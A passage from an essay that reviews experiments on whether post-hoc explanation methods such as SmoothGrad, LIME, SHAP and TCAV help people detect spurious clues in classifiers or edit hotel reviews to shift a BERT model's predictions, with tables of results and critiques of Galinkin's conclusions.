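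Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw predictions with maps from SmoothGrad, plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a model with the false background clue. Most participants said the maps of the faulty model did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

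They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Checking predictions is a sensible way to judge a model, and it doesn't require explanations. It works less well when a model relies on a false clue, because the predictions stay correct until the clue disappears. Explanations would therefore be most valuable in that case.

### Faults that nobody suspects

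A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular clue can test this directly by adding the clue to an image and running the model again. Finding a clue that nobody has thought of is harder. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested SmoothGrad and other methods on this harder task, but not LIME or SHAP.

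They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To each set they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, always in images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes changed more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for all the signals. For the tag, SmoothGrad's maps gave these average similarities:

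| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, image with tag, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Normal model, image with tag, against the same ideal map | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Faulty model against normal model, image without tag | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The faulty model's maps highlight the tag (first row), but only slightly more than the normal model's maps do, even though the normal model ignores the tag. For knees and dogs, the difference is within the margin of error. A developer who saw the tag highlighted on a knee X-ray would therefore learn very little about whether the model relied on it.

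The last row covers a developer who has only images without the tag. The two models' maps did differ, since values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. However, a developer normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, and the map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. A model's dependence on the blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the attribution methods showed it reliably.

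Tables have an advantage here, since every column is present for every applicant. Suppose a hidden marker lowers the output of the bank's model by 0.30 and 2% of the background rows have it. SHAP gives the marker a score of +0.006 for an applicant without it, which few people would notice among larger scores. Explaining a varied set of applicants, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with messages, makes the bank more likely to include someone who has the marker.

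Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. The researchers warned one group about possible false clues and did not warn the other. Participants again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5. The table gives the medians:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
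|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defined, such as a hospital tag. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective when people did not know what to look for.

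For SmoothGrad, that conclusion is slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw its maps rated the faulty model one point lower than people who saw no explanation, while both groups rated the normal model the same. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful of the faulty model specifically. But their median rating of that model was 3, which means they were undecided, and an undecided developer may still release it.

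The husky experiment contradicts this less than it seems to, because those students saw the false clue in the test images, along with two mistakes it had caused, and the researchers asked them how the classifier worked. For unknown clues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues more optimistically that some of them may be effective. Such a measure can identify promising methods, but only an experiment with people can show whether developers would notice the difference.

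### Editing hotel reviews

Galinkin cites *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which people changed the input instead of the model. It used classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. BERT, a neural network for text, was right 89.8% of the time. People manage only about 60%, so participants had few useful beliefs of their own to rely on.

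The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's prediction for each hotel review, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident in that prediction, without changing the review's opinion of the hotel. They had three minutes per review and saw the confidence change as they typed. Most groups also saw highlighted words in the 20 practice reviews. The researchers mixed in ten test reviews without highlighted words.

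One kind of highlighting came from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews. It gives each word one weight for all reviews, so it is a global explanation. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that this model associated most strongly with each class. For BERT, the results were:

| Help during practice | Fall in confidence, practice (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) | Predictions reversed, test |
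|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Linear imitation | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Linear imitation and word list | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

LIME didn't help in either phase. Its lower test results could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its effect on the fall in confidence runs from −8.6 to +2.8 points. The linear imitation with the word list more than doubled the fall. Galinkin attributes a significant advantage to the linear model's weights, but in the test phase the weights alone narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level, and the word list made a clearer difference.

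A word list is easier to apply to new reviews than LIME's weights for a single review, but this can't explain the results of the practice phase, when participants saw LIME's highlights on the review they were editing. Participants did use the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions changed a word among the top fifth of highlighted words, but these edits were less effective than edits to words highlighted by the other methods. This may be because LIME estimates the effect of removing a word, while a substitution also adds a new one.

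These results count against LIME for this task, but not against post-hoc explanations in general, because the linear model that imitates BERT is also a post-hoc explanation. They support Galinkin's verdict on usability only indirectly, because nobody in the experiment changed BERT, and finding words that fool a classifier is a different skill from deciding which words it should ignore. The two skills are related, since a developer who knows that BERT associates "my family" with fake reviews could add genuine reviews that mention families and retrain it, but Arora and colleagues did not test that step.

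Galinkin does not discuss the word-removal experiment from the paper that introduced LIME, although the experiment meets his definition of usability. The experiment lacks only a group that removes words without seeing explanations. Adding that group and evaluating every retrained classifier on new websites would test his claim directly.
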